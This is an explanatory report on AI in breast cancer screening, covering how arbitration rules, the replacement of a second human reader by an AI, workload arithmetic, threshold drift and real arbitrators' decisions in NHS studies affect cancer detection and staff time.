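# When clinicians and AI disagree: arbitration, fewer human readers and the preservation of expertise

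## How two human readers and an arbitrator reach a decision

Breast cancer screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while treatment still works well. In most European programmes, two people assess each X-ray, or mammogram, and a third person or a panel decides when they disagree. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now assess the same images, and understaffed health services want to know whether these systems can take over some of the human work. Any service that tries this needs a rule for cases where the AI and the clinician disagree.

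Other parts of medicine face the same problem, but breast screening has the most evidence because it already had a formal way of settling disagreements and its programmes follow women for years afterwards. Researchers have mostly asked whether a service with fewer human readers finds as many cancers and sends as few healthy women for further tests. Good results on these measures alone cannot show whether the remaining human readers keep their skills, independence and role.

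In double reading, two people judge every image. Every arrangement with AI changes this process, so this section explains how it works without AI.

### From first read to outcome

The breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram every three years. The first reader may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially qualified radiographer. This reader looks at the images, usually four, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. A second reader then decides the same question. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, describe this pathway and examine it in the records of 50,000 women from two London centres.

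Some countries ask readers to grade their suspicion rather than answer yes or no. In the Norwegian programme, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and the case is closed as negative if both radiologists give a score of 1.

Programmes also differ on whether the second reader may see the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems allow this and that European guidelines make no recommendation either way. The results in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggest that second readers who can see the first opinion copy some of its recalls. Where only disagreements go to arbitration, a copied recall counts as an agreement, so the woman is sent to the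 clinic without an arbitrator reviewing her case. Recalls and false alarms therefore increase. The effect on the number of cancers found was unclear.

If both readers clear the images, the woman gets a clear result and waits for her next invitation. If one would recall her and the other would not, the case is discordant and goes to arbitration. The arbitrator may be a single, highly experienced third reader, as in the Australian programme that *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* describes. Arbitration may also be done by a pair who must agree (the London study used pairs) or by a panel. Swedish programmes call arbitration "consensus discussion". Whoever arbitrates makes the final decision on recall.

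A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic. In Ireland, according to *Breast Cancer Detection*, staff there may take more X-ray views, do an ultrasound scan or take a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. If a recalled woman does, hers is called a screen-detected cancer. For women with a clear result, the programme learns only later whether the readers were right. A cancer found between two screens is called an interval cancer, and one that readers find at the following screen is called a next-round cancer.

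### Two rules for what goes to arbitration

NHS centres use one of two rules for arbitration. Under the discordant-only rule, arbitrators see only the cases on which the two readers disagree. Under the all-recalls rule, they see every case that either reader would recall, including those that both would recall. Under either rule, arbitrators do not see cases that both readers have cleared, so they cannot catch a cancer that both readers miss.

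With human readers only, 3.9% of examinations went to arbitration at the London study's discordant-only centre and 11.3% at its all-recalls centre. Agreed recalls account for only part of that gap. Among women without cancer, at least one reader wanted a recall in 6.4% of cases at the discordant-only centre and 11.2% at the all-recalls centre. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the arbitration practice itself. Readers who know that colleagues will check every recall apparently feel able to flag more cases. After arbitration, both centres correctly cleared between 96% and 97% of the women without cancer.

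The arbitration rule seems to change how people read, as well as what happens to the cases they flag. There is little research on the all-recalls rule, though. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) found no published articles on holding a consensus discussion when both readers want a recall.

### What arbitration gains and what it costs

A second reader finds cancers that the first one missed but also adds false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 examinations, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women and the share of women recalled from 3.0% to 3.6%. This is six extra recalls per 1,000 women for a little under one extra cancer. Until 2015, according to *The Impact of Preoperative Breast MRI on Surgical Margin Status*,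 Dutch programmes recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, without a consensus meeting. Since then, a third radiologist has read those cases.

Arbitration is meant to dismiss most of the false alarms while losing few of the cancers. The European Commission reviewers pooled three studies with 252,240 participants to compare double reading, with consensus or arbitration, against a single reader. Per 1,000 women, seven of whom have cancer, the single reader finds five of the cancers and the two readers find six, while false alarms fall from 50 to 40. A separate pooling of four studies in the same guideline found about four more false alarms per 1,000 with double reading, and neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no change. The evidence is firmer for interval cancers, which fell from 220 to 172 per 100,000 mammograms. The accuracy studies all date from the era of X-ray film,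 and the reviewers noted that double reading helped most where the readers were not highly experienced.

*Screening-detected breast cancers* reports that, in Norwegian records, only one of the two readers had flagged 1,326 of 5,611 screen-detected cancers (23.6%). A single reader would on average have missed half of those, about 12% of the total. Consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 other examinations, and 117 of the women later had an interval cancer, accounting for 6.5% of all interval cancers.

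The best-known study of human-only consensus, by Nuala Healy and colleagues in Dublin, appeared in *Radiology* in 2020. According to AuntMinnie's trade press report *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, two radiologists independently read each of 187,333 screening examinations between 2010 and 2014. They disagreed on 1.3% of them, and a panel of three to five radiologists, which could include the original readers, discussed those cases at biweekly meetings. The panel referred 40% of the women for further tests and returned 60% to routine screening. The referred women had 108 cancers, 9.4% of all those diagnosed.

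Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* reports that the panel discussed 2,565 women, which means that about 1,540 avoided a recall. Among the women not recalled, it reports eight interval cancers over the five years. Of the 1,285 who came back for a later screen, 12 had a cancer at the spot the panel had discussed. On these figures, there were about 20 later cancers, compared with 108 found and 1,540 recalls avoided. The true number of later cancers may be higher, since this was a single centre and, as AuntMinnie reports, its documentation of interval cancers was poor. A smaller, more recent count from a unit in Northern Ireland shows a similar recall rate. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, report 815 discordant cases over two years, of which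 the consensus meeting recalled 38% and found 40 cancers.

The London data allow a direct estimate of the exchange. Suppose first that the centres had recalled every woman whom either human reader flagged. They would have recalled 8.7% of the women without cancer, and arbitration brought that down to 3.5%. Per 1,000 women screened, it spared about 51 a needless recall. It also cleared about 1.2 women per 1,000 who did have a cancer or whose cancer came to light by the next round, and roughly half of those were cancers that the NHS had found at the time. (The arbitrators here were pairs of readers who judged old cases afresh for the study, so these are not the decisions that the centres made in real life.)

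### How to count success

The measures researchers use all come from the same few counts. The table scales the human-only results of Warren and colleagues down to 1,000 women, of whom 7.7 had a screen-detected cancer, 3.0 an interval cancer and 5.2 a next-round cancer.

| Measure | Definition | Result per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | share of all women who get a recall | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |
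| Cancer detection rate | recalled women with cancer, per 1,000 screened | 7.6 |
| Positive predictive value | share of recalled women who prove to have cancer | 7.6 of 42 (18%) |
| Specificity | share of women without cancer who get no recall | 950 of 984 (96.5%) |
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers only | share of women with cancer who get a recall | 7.1 of 7.7 (93%) |
| Sensitivity, with interval cancers added | the same | 7.3 of 10.7 (68%) |
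| Sensitivity, with next-round cancers added too | the same | 7.6 of 15.9 (48%) |

Sensitivity drops from 93% to 48% even though nobody's decisions change, because the number of women with cancer doubles while the number of them who were recalled stays almost the same from row to row. A study that leaves out later cancers measures sensitivity only on cancers that readers had already found, so a real programme would score 100% by definition. The London figure is slightly lower only because the new pairs of arbitrators cleared some women whom the NHS had recalled.

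The 48% figure is harsh on readers because it treats every interval and next-round cancer as one they could have caught. The Australian paper *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* points out that some cancers develop after the screen and leave no sign on the earlier image, so only a careful review can tell which were misses. Warren and colleagues counted them all because they wanted to see whether an AI could detect cancers earlier than people do. Two studies can therefore report very different sensitivities for equally good readers, and a comparison makes sense only within one study or between studies with the same follow-up.

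### Non-inferiority

Most trials of AI in screening aim to show that the new arrangement is non-inferior, which means not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. The London study used a margin of five percentage points. With an AI in place of the second reader, sensitivity after arbitration was 1.2 points higher than with two humans, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. The lower limit is well within the margin, so the AI arrangement met the criterion for non-inferiority.

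A pass of this kind doesn't establish that the two arrangements are equal, and how much it does establish depends on the margin. Five points of sensitivity in this group is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women. The UK carries out some 2 million screening examinations a year, so a loss just inside the margin could mean close to 1,600 more cancers a year missed at that screen. The margin also looks wide next to the benefit of the second reader. In the European Commission figures, double reading raised sensitivity from 75% to 83%, so a replacement could in principle lose more than half of that gain and still pass. This comparison is rough because the two studies count later cancers differently. The London result was far better than the margin required, but anyone reading other trials should check the confidence interval before relying on the term "non-inferior".

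Non-inferiority trials have another limit, whatever margin is chosen, because they compare totals. Two arrangements can find the same number of cancers but in different women, or with people doing quite different work. A trial could show that a service with one human reader matches a service with two without showing whether that reader judges as independently as before or will be as skilled in ten years.

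### Why services want fewer readings

Double reading takes two trained people for every examination, which in the UK means about 4 million readings a year before any arbitration. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK radiology department responded, puts the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. It was 29% a year earlier, though the College warns that changes in its method make years hard to compare. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes, because the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year and the workforce by only 3.9%. It also forecasts that 22% of breast radiologists will retire.

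These numbers describe radiology as a whole, so they do not measure the gap in breast screening, where radiographers do part of the reading. The Royal College of Radiologists also has an interest in arguing for more posts. Three-quarters of radiology departments use AI, but only one in five told the College that it had reduced their workload. In a statement on an NHS trial of AI-assisted screening, *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the College warned that the tool will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

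### Where an AI can enter

How much human reading an AI could save depends on where in the pathway a service puts it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, sorted 13 studies with about a million examinations by the job that the AI did. Their review and the studies in it cover five possibilities:

- As a second reader, the AI replaces one of the two humans and a human arbitrator settles its disagreements with the other, of which there tend to be more than between two people.
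- As a third reader, it gives an opinion on top of two human ones, so that a case can go to arbitration on the AI's warning alone.
- In triage, the AI's score determines how many people read the image, for instance one for a low score and two for a high score, where national rules permit fewer than two.
- In deferral, which Sossavi and colleagues call decision referral, the AI clears the cases it scores as clearly normal, recalls those it scores as clearly abnormal, and passes the rest to human readers.
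- As an on-screen aid, it marks suspicious areas or displays a score while the human readers work, and has no vote of its own.

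## Replacing the second reader: counting disagreements and work

When an AI replaces the second reader, each examination it can process needs one human reading instead of two. Arbitration takes up some of the time saved, because an AI and a human usually disagree more often than two humans do, and settling a disagreement takes longer than a first reading. To estimate how much work an AI would save, a service has to count both the readings saved and the extra arbitration.

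### How many cases reach arbitration

Let h be the share of women whom the human reader would recall, a the share whom the AI would recall, and b the share whom both would recall. The human alone then flags h − b of the women, and the AI alone flags a − b. Under the discordant-only rule, arbitrators see these two groups and nobody else:

(h − b) + (a − b) = h + a − 2b

The all-recalls rule adds the women whom both would recall:

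(h + a − 2b) + b = h + a − b

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that first readers at five NHS services recalled 5.5% of women (h) and that Google's AI would have recalled 6.5% (a). Suppose, for illustration, that both would recall the same 2% (b). Out of 1,000 women, the human flags 55 and the AI flags 65, including 20 flagged by both. The human alone flags 35 and the AI alone flags 45, so under the discordant-only rule 80 women go to arbitration and the 20 flagged by both go straight to the assessment clinic. Under the all-recalls rule, all 100 go to arbitration.

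The number of women sent to arbitration depends on b as well as on the two recall rates. With the same h and a but a b of 3.5%, arbitrators see 50 women under the discordant-only rule and 85 under the all-recalls rule. Whenever b falls by one woman while h and a stay the same, the human and the AI recall two different women instead of the same one. Each such loss of agreement adds two arbitration cases under the discordant-only rule and one under the all-recalls rule.

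The formula also implies that the disagreement rate cannot be smaller than the gap between the two recall rates. Even if the AI flagged every woman the human flagged, it would flag another 10 per 1,000, because its recall rate is higher by that amount.

### Why an AI disagrees more than a colleague

Second readers who can see the first opinion tend to copy some of its recalls. In the 1.1 million English examinations in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the second reader disagreed with the first reader's recall in 33.0% of cases when the opinion was visible and 38.6% when the software hid it. Putting the study's recall rates into the formula gives a b of about 3.6% with the opinion visible and 3.1% with it hidden. An AI reader works from the images alone, so it cannot copy the first reader's recalls.

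Human readers also defer to seniority. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that, in Scottish records, second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two readers always agree. Each 0.1 rise in kappa was associated with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in the share of cases that needed arbitration.

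Whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion explains only a little of the difference between an AI and a human second reader, though. Across all the English examinations, the two readers disagreed on 3.57% of women when the first opinion was hidden and 3.37% when it was visible, a difference of 0.2 points. But at one London centre, replacing the second reader with an AI raised the arbitration rate by 5.5 points. The English comparison is imperfect, because centres that hide the first opinion may differ in other ways and readers there could still have checked the paper notes. But there is no sign of a bigger effect in the services that Kelly and colleagues studied. Among the three that arbitrated only disagreements, the one that hid the first opinion sent 3.4% of women to arbitration, and the two that showed it sent 3.9% and 2.7%.

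A more important reason may be that human readers compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, while Google's AI uses only the four current images. A reader who sees that a suspicious spot has looked the same for six years can decide not to recall her. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. At women's first screens, when there are no earlier images to compare, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader 11.8%. At later screens, their figures imply that the AI recalled about 6.4% and the first reader about 4.5%.

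### The study of five NHS services

Kelly and colleagues drew 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each of five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016, and kept 115,973 after exclusions. Three of the services arbitrated only disagreements and two arbitrated all recalls. The researchers ran the AI on the old images and compared its decisions with those of the original first reader, who had not seen anyone else's opinion. They counted every cancer found within 39 months.

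The AI would have recalled 54.1% of the women with cancer, counting interval and next-round cancers, while the first reader recalled 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the first reader, a difference well within the study's non-inferiority margin of five points. Per 1,000 women, the AI would have recalled about ten more than the first reader and flagged about two more cancers.

Google built the system, and its researchers co-wrote the study. The sample also differs a little from a normal screening population. The team replaced most women who had no follow-up screen with women who did, so those who attend irregularly may be under-represented. It also added interval cancers from other years because the services' own records were incomplete.

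The researchers then simulated a service in which the AI replaced the second reader. They paired each first reader's historical decision with the AI's, applied the local arbitration rule and counted the cases that would need an arbitrator. The count rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. They also report 17.7% more cancers detected at the all-recalls services and 20.2% more at the discordant-only ones. Those figures include cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration. In a linked study, many of the same researchers gave such cases to real arbitrators, and most of the gain disappeared.

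### From counts to working time

To compare the two arrangements, Kelly and colleagues treated one arbitration as equal to five readings. If R is the number of ordinary readings and A the number of arbitrations, the workload is:

W = R + 5A

With two human readers, this gives 249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616 readings. With one human and the AI, it gives 133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983, which is 92,633 (32.1%) fewer.

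Ordinary readings fall by 46.4% instead of half because the AI cannot process some examinations, such as those of women with breast implants and those without exactly four images. Based on the totals, 8,985 women, about 7%, would still need two human readers.

Replacing the second reader saves 115,973 readings and adds 4,668 arbitrations, or one arbitration for every 24.8 readings saved. The saving in staff time would therefore vanish only if an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading, rather than the assumed five times. At the researchers' average of 25 seconds per reading, that would be more than ten minutes of staff time per arbitrated case.

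The mix of work changes as well as the amount. On the same figures, arbitration takes up 13% of human time with two readers and 32% with one reader and an AI. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read but not arbitrate. In such a service, using the AI would free radiographers' time but add work for the staff who are allowed to arbitrate, who may already be in the shortest supply.

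### The same AI under two arbitration rules

The linked study by Warren and colleagues used the two London services among Kelly's five, so it covers many of the same women and is not independent evidence on how often the AI disagrees. It does give separate arbitration counts for each centre. When the AI replaced the second reader, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%) at the discordant-only centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%) at the all-recalls centre.

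The formulas explain most of this contrast. The published results before arbitration imply that, at the discordant-only centre, the share of women whom at least one reader flagged rose from about 7.1% to 10.9%, while the share whom both readers agreed to recall fell from about 3.3% to 1.6%. Under that centre's rule, both changes send more women to arbitration. (The centre compared opinions breast by breast, so it counted a disagreement if the two readers would recall a woman for different breasts.) At the all-recalls centre, arbitrators already saw every woman whom either reader flagged, so they gained no new case when readers stopped agreeing on a recall. That centre also started from a much higher number, which makes its percentage increase look smaller.

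Warren and colleagues report that the AI reduced reading time by 36% at the discordant-only centre and by 44% at the all-recalls centre. They too count an arbitration as five readings, but the formula gives smaller savings. At the discordant-only centre, the workload falls from 46,038 + 5 × 891 = 50,493 to 23,019 + 5 × 2,158 = 33,809, a saving of 33%. At the all-recalls centre, it falls from 45,166 + 5 × 2,558 = 57,956 to 22,583 + 5 × 3,125 = 38,208, a saving of 34%.

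The published percentages were probably calculated by dividing the time saved by the time spent on ordinary readings alone (16,684 ÷ 46,038 and 19,748 ÷ 45,166), which reproduces them exactly but leaves out the time spent on arbitration under the two-human arrangement. This omission matters most at the all-recalls centre, where arbitration was already a large part of the work, and correcting it removes nearly all of that centre's apparent advantage. Including the 4,354 women whom the AI could not process, who would still need two readers, lowers the combined saving for both centres to about 31%, close to Kelly's result.

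### How long an arbitration takes

Both studies take the factor of five from a British study published in 2005, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single reading 25 seconds. Newer measurements from Norway suggest a higher factor. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) analysed 438,484 readings timed by the Norwegian screening database. The median was also 25 seconds, but the mean was 41 seconds because some readings took far longer. A consensus discussion lasted 132 seconds on average, as in the British study, and occupied two or sometimes three radiologists. Assuming 2.5 radiologists per discussion, this amounts to 330 seconds of staff time, or about eight readings of average length.

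Hovda and colleagues rounded the times up in their own estimates to avoid underestimating work done outside the timed intervals. They allowed one minute for a reading and five minutes for a consensus discussion between 2.5 radiologists, which makes one discussion equal to 12.5 readings. The table applies all three factors to the British counts.

| Setting | Readings saved | Arbitrations added | Time saved if an arbitration equals 5 readings | 8 readings | 12.5 readings | Factor at which the saving vanishes |
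|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, five services | 115,973 | 4,668 | 32% | 25% | 17% | 25 |
| Warren and colleagues, discordant-only centre | 23,019 | 1,267 | 33% | 24% | 13% | 18 |
| Warren and colleagues, all-recalls centre | 22,583 | 567 | 34% | 27% | 20% | 40 |

A saving remains in every case, but at the discordant-only centre it drops from a third to an eighth. Before a service relies on a figure of 30% or more, it should time its own arbitrations and count how many people take part in each.

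Evidence from Aberdeen suggests the opposite. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran a different AI alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women. Staff reviewed each case that the AI flagged but the normal process had cleared, and finished 63% of these reviews within 30 seconds. At that speed, a review takes little longer than a reading. However, these cases may have been unusually quick because two people had already seen the images and the woman had been cleared. An arbitrator with only one human opinion and one AI opinion has less information to start with.

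The Aberdeen results also show that the reduction in human readings depends on the number of arbitrators. In the main arrangement that de Vries and colleagues modelled, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that the woman needed no recall, and people also reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged. Human readings fell by 31% with one reviewer for each of these cases, 25% with two and 19% with three. The AI alone had flagged 12.4% of the women, so each additional reviewer made the reduction about six percentage points smaller.

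Even a large percentage cut in reading time may save little of a radiologist's total working time. Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only about 9% of their time reading screening mammograms. If AI halved that, the whole country would save 3.3 years of full-time work annually, across 70.7 full-time posts. Consensus discussions take another 2.9 years, so a 60% increase, as in Kelly's data, would use up about half of the saving. Recalls have an even larger effect because each one takes about an hour of a radiologist's time at the clinic. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional clinic work would exceed the reading time saved.

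If Kelly's sample is scaled up to the UK's 2 million examinations a year, the same arithmetic gives a rough saving of 1.5 million readings. At 25 seconds per reading, that is about 10,300 hours, or eight full-time posts if each post is 180 seven-hour days, as the Norwegian estimate assumes. At a minute per reading, it is about 20 posts. These figures only indicate the scale, because nobody can read mammograms all day and the freed hours would be spread over many people. Both are very small compared with the shortfall of 2,313 consultant radiologists across all of British radiology.

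### The operating point and the London live test

All these counts depend on the AI's recall rate staying where the researchers set it. The AI gives each examination a score, and the operating point is the score above which it recommends recall. If a service lowers the operating point, the AI flags more women with cancer and more women without it. This raises the AI's recall rate, a in the formula, and usually the number of arbitrations. Kelly and colleagues chose a separate operating point for each service from that service's older images, and they prioritised finding more cancers over avoiding false alarms.

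The AI then ran live at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, processing the images of 9,266 women in the background without influencing anyone's care. Its operating points came from images taken around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at the first service, where the human first reader recalled 3.8%. At the second service, the AI recommended recall for 12.3% and the human first reader recalled 5.3%.

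The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate to be below 2.5 times that of two human readers. To meet these targets, it raised the AI's threshold at both services. In the following weeks, the AI's recall rate at the first service was 6.7% and the human's was 4.7%, exactly the two-point limit. At the second service, the AI's rate was still 10% and the human's was 4.7%, so the higher threshold did not meet the recall target there.

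If the AI had actually served as the second reader at the first service, the original threshold would have sent many more women to arbitration. Under the discordant-only rule, at least 7.5% would have gone, the difference between 11.3% and 3.8%. If both readers had flagged the same 1.6% of women, as in the older records from the discordant-only London centre, the figure would have been 11.9%, compared with 3.9% for two humans in those records. The service would still have saved about 27% of its time if each arbitration took as long as five readings, but nothing if it took as long as 12.5.

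The AI could still tell cancers from normal images as well as before. The usual measure of this ability, the chance that a case with cancer gets a higher score than a case without, was about 98% per breast in both the old and the new data. But the general level of the scores had moved, which left the threshold in the wrong place. Kelly and colleagues suggest several possible causes. X-ray machines had changed, and in the older data the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also begun to recall a smaller share of women, and the women in the live test differed somewhat from those in the earlier sample. This kind of shift between the data used to set up an AI and the data it later processes is called drift.

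The researchers think moving the threshold can correct a moderate drift, but a large change in the images may require retraining the AI. Noticing the drift is harder, because it may take three years to find out whether a woman who got a clear result had cancer. The team therefore had to use the recall rate as a substitute. A high recall rate can mean more false alarms or more cancer among the women screened, and both the AI's figures and the readers' varied a great deal from week to week.

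Aberdeen had a milder version of the same problem. The AI there recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in earlier data from the same site, possibly because of a software update to the X-ray machines. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating the AI before the study began, but de Vries and colleagues could not do so because of time and governance constraints. They halted further changes to the machines during the study, which a permanent service could not do. A permanent service has to have someone monitor the AI's recall rate, investigate changes and approve new thresholds. The workload formula omits this work, and Hovda and colleagues note that some of it would fall to radiologists and medical physicists, who are already scarce.

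### Earlier studies simulated the arbitrator

Researchers can count disagreements from old records, but they need an arbitrator's decisions to work out what would have happened to the women. If an AI flags a woman whom both human readers cleared, the records contain no arbitration decision for her. Most retrospective studies before Warren's used a rule to supply the missing decisions.

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma et al., 2023) used the historical arbitration decision where one existed and the historical second reader's opinion otherwise. When both human readers had cleared a woman, that opinion was "no recall", so it overrode any AI recommendation to recall her. The simulation therefore could not count cancers that the AI detected after both humans had missed them, or needless recalls that the AI would have caused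 among women both had cleared. The recall rate was 2.8% with and without the AI, partly because of this rule.

A Danish study of 257,671 examinations used the same rule and tested two operating points, one that matched human sensitivity and one that matched human specificity. According to the review by Sossavi and colleagues, arbitrations rose by 78% at the more sensitive setting and by 38% at the more specific one. The simulated service found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women at the first setting and 5.1 at the second, compared with 5.7 for two human readers. Neither difference from the human result was statistically significant, but a service that chose the setting with fewer arbitrations might find fewer cancers.

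Across the studies in that review, the change in arbitrations ranges from a 305% rise in Western Australia, at one of two thresholds, to a 21% fall in a prospective Swedish study. According to the formulas, arbitrations can fall only if the AI flags fewer women than the reader it replaces or agrees with the remaining reader more often. AI therefore does not have to increase arbitration, but it did at the operating points British researchers chose. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that retrospective simulations risk underestimating the arbitration burden, and the London live test showed one way this can happen.

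Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell (2024) returned to their Western Australian data in *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* to test how much the results depended on the simulated arbitrator. Of 108,970 consecutive examinations, 20,120 (18%) were disagreements between a radiologist and the AI that no real arbitrator had seen. The researchers assigned recall decisions at random instead of always overruling the AI, and varied how often the simulated arbitrators recalled women with and without cancer.

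If real arbitrators recalled more than 6.5% of the women without cancer in this group, the whole programme's recall rate would exceed its existing 3.38%. To be reasonably sure of finding more cancers than the existing programme, they would have to recall at least 63% of the interval cancers among the disputed cases, even if they recalled every screen-detected cancer. If they recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they would have to recall at least 91% of the interval cancers. Marinovich and colleagues concluded that detection would improve only if arbitrators caught most of the disputed interval cancers. In Warren's study, real arbitrators recalled only about a quarter of the interval cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged.

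## What arbitrators do when the AI recalls and the human does not

To see what real arbitrators would decide, Warren and colleagues replayed the screening of the 50,000 women from their two London centres and analysed 45,602 after exclusions. Each woman's case went through two versions of the pathway. The human arm used the opinions of the two readers who had originally judged her images, and the AI arm replaced the second reader with Google's AI.

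When the centre's own rule called for arbitration, a pair of accredited readers made a new decision on the case. The pairs carried out 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The researchers had them arbitrate the human-arm cases again, rather than reuse the historical decisions, so that both arms were judged under the same conditions.

### What a pair saw, and in what order

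The 22 arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers. On average they had 13.5 years of experience and read 6,000 examinations a year, but only one had used AI before. Google trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases that showed the AI's decision beside the true outcome. They then practised on 28 pilot cases. The sessions took place outside working hours, and the pairs changed depending on who was free. Each batch of ten mixed cases from the two arms.

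Each pair looked at the current images, then at any from the previous screening round, before seeing anyone's opinion. In the human arm, they then received a transcript of both original readers' notes and sketches. In the AI arm, they received the first reader's notes together with a copy of the images on which the AI had drawn boxes around suspicious areas.

The AI calculates a score for each box and bases its recall recommendation on the highest one. The pairs saw only the boxes that had passed the operating point, without their scores. They also had no indication whether the AI had reacted to a lump, a calcium deposit or something else.

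The two arbitrators then agreed on a decision and drew their own box around anything they wanted the clinic to investigate. They recorded whether the earlier images had changed their decision and, in the AI arm, how satisfied they were with the AI's assessment. They always knew which arm a case belonged to because the boxes revealed it, but the viewing order let them form their own impression before seeing the human's or the AI's opinion.

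The arbitrators were real, but the public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), describes this part of the project as simulated use of the AI on old data. No woman was waiting for the result, so a pair who overruled the AI risked nothing. For 954 women, the first reader's notes gave an opinion but no location, though excluding these women did not change the main finding. Warren and colleagues describe accuracy after arbitration as their prespecified endpoint, but the registry does not list it and gives the AI's own accuracy as the primary outcome.

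### The result after arbitration

The AI arm had a sensitivity of 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for the human arm, and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 96.5%, so it was non-inferior on both at the five-point margin. The cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, and the recall rates were 3.9% and 4.2%, respectively. The differences in detection and recall were not statistically significant.

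The small gain in specificity came entirely from the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Specificity there rose from 96.4% to 97.0%, and the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. At the all-recalls centre, specificity was 96.6% in both arms. The arbitration rule probably explains the difference, because with the AI as second reader, fewer recalls at the disagreements-only centre bypassed arbitration, and the pairs turned down most of the proposed recalls.

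Warren and colleagues found no notable differences between the arms in the groups of women they compared, although most groups were too small to rule them out. The result for Siemens machines deserves a follow-up. Among 35 women with cancer whose images came from these machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm (confidence interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference). Siemens supplies 16% of the machines in the NHS programme, but its images made up 0.9% of the AI's training data. If the AI is weaker on Siemens images, arbitrators did not make up for it.

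### What arbitration removed

Before arbitration, the AI arm seemed far better at finding cancer early. The first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, while the two readers in the human arm flagged 15.4% and 12.8%. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 8.1% in the AI arm and to 5.9% and 5.5% in the human arm. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of women.

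| Women | Total | Human arm: flagged by either reader | Human arm: recalled in the end | AI arm: flagged by either reader | AI arm: recalled in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancer | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All women with cancer | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

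The AI arm flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration, but only nine more were recalled after it. Ten more women with interval or next-round cancers were recalled, and one fewer with a screen-detected cancer. The confidence intervals for the interval and next-round cancers overlap widely, so the difference of ten could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

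Arbitrators also dismissed many later cancers when no AI was involved. In the human arm, 30 of the 51 later cancers that a reader had flagged (59%) ended with a clear result, compared with three-quarters in the AI arm. The pairs also dismissed more false alarms in the AI arm, about 73% compared with 60% in the human arm.

Arbitrators in the AI arm cleared 117 women who had cancer or later proved to have it. In 24 of these cases, only the human first reader had recommended a recall. In the other 93, the AI had recommended it. The claim that arbitrators discarded the AI's early warnings rests on these 93 cases: 13 screen-detected, 28 interval and 52 next-round cancers. The AI also recommended recalling 3,124 women without cancer, and arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 (74%) of them.

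The published shares of women with at least one AI box imply that the AI flagged about 332 of the screen-detected cancers and 105 of the later ones. The pairs overruled 13 of the 332 (4%) and 80 of the 105 (76%). They were very good at telling the cancers that the NHS had found at the time from false alarms. But they dismissed the AI's warnings about later cancers at almost the same rate as its false alarms, which suggests that they could not use the images and boxes to distinguish between the two.

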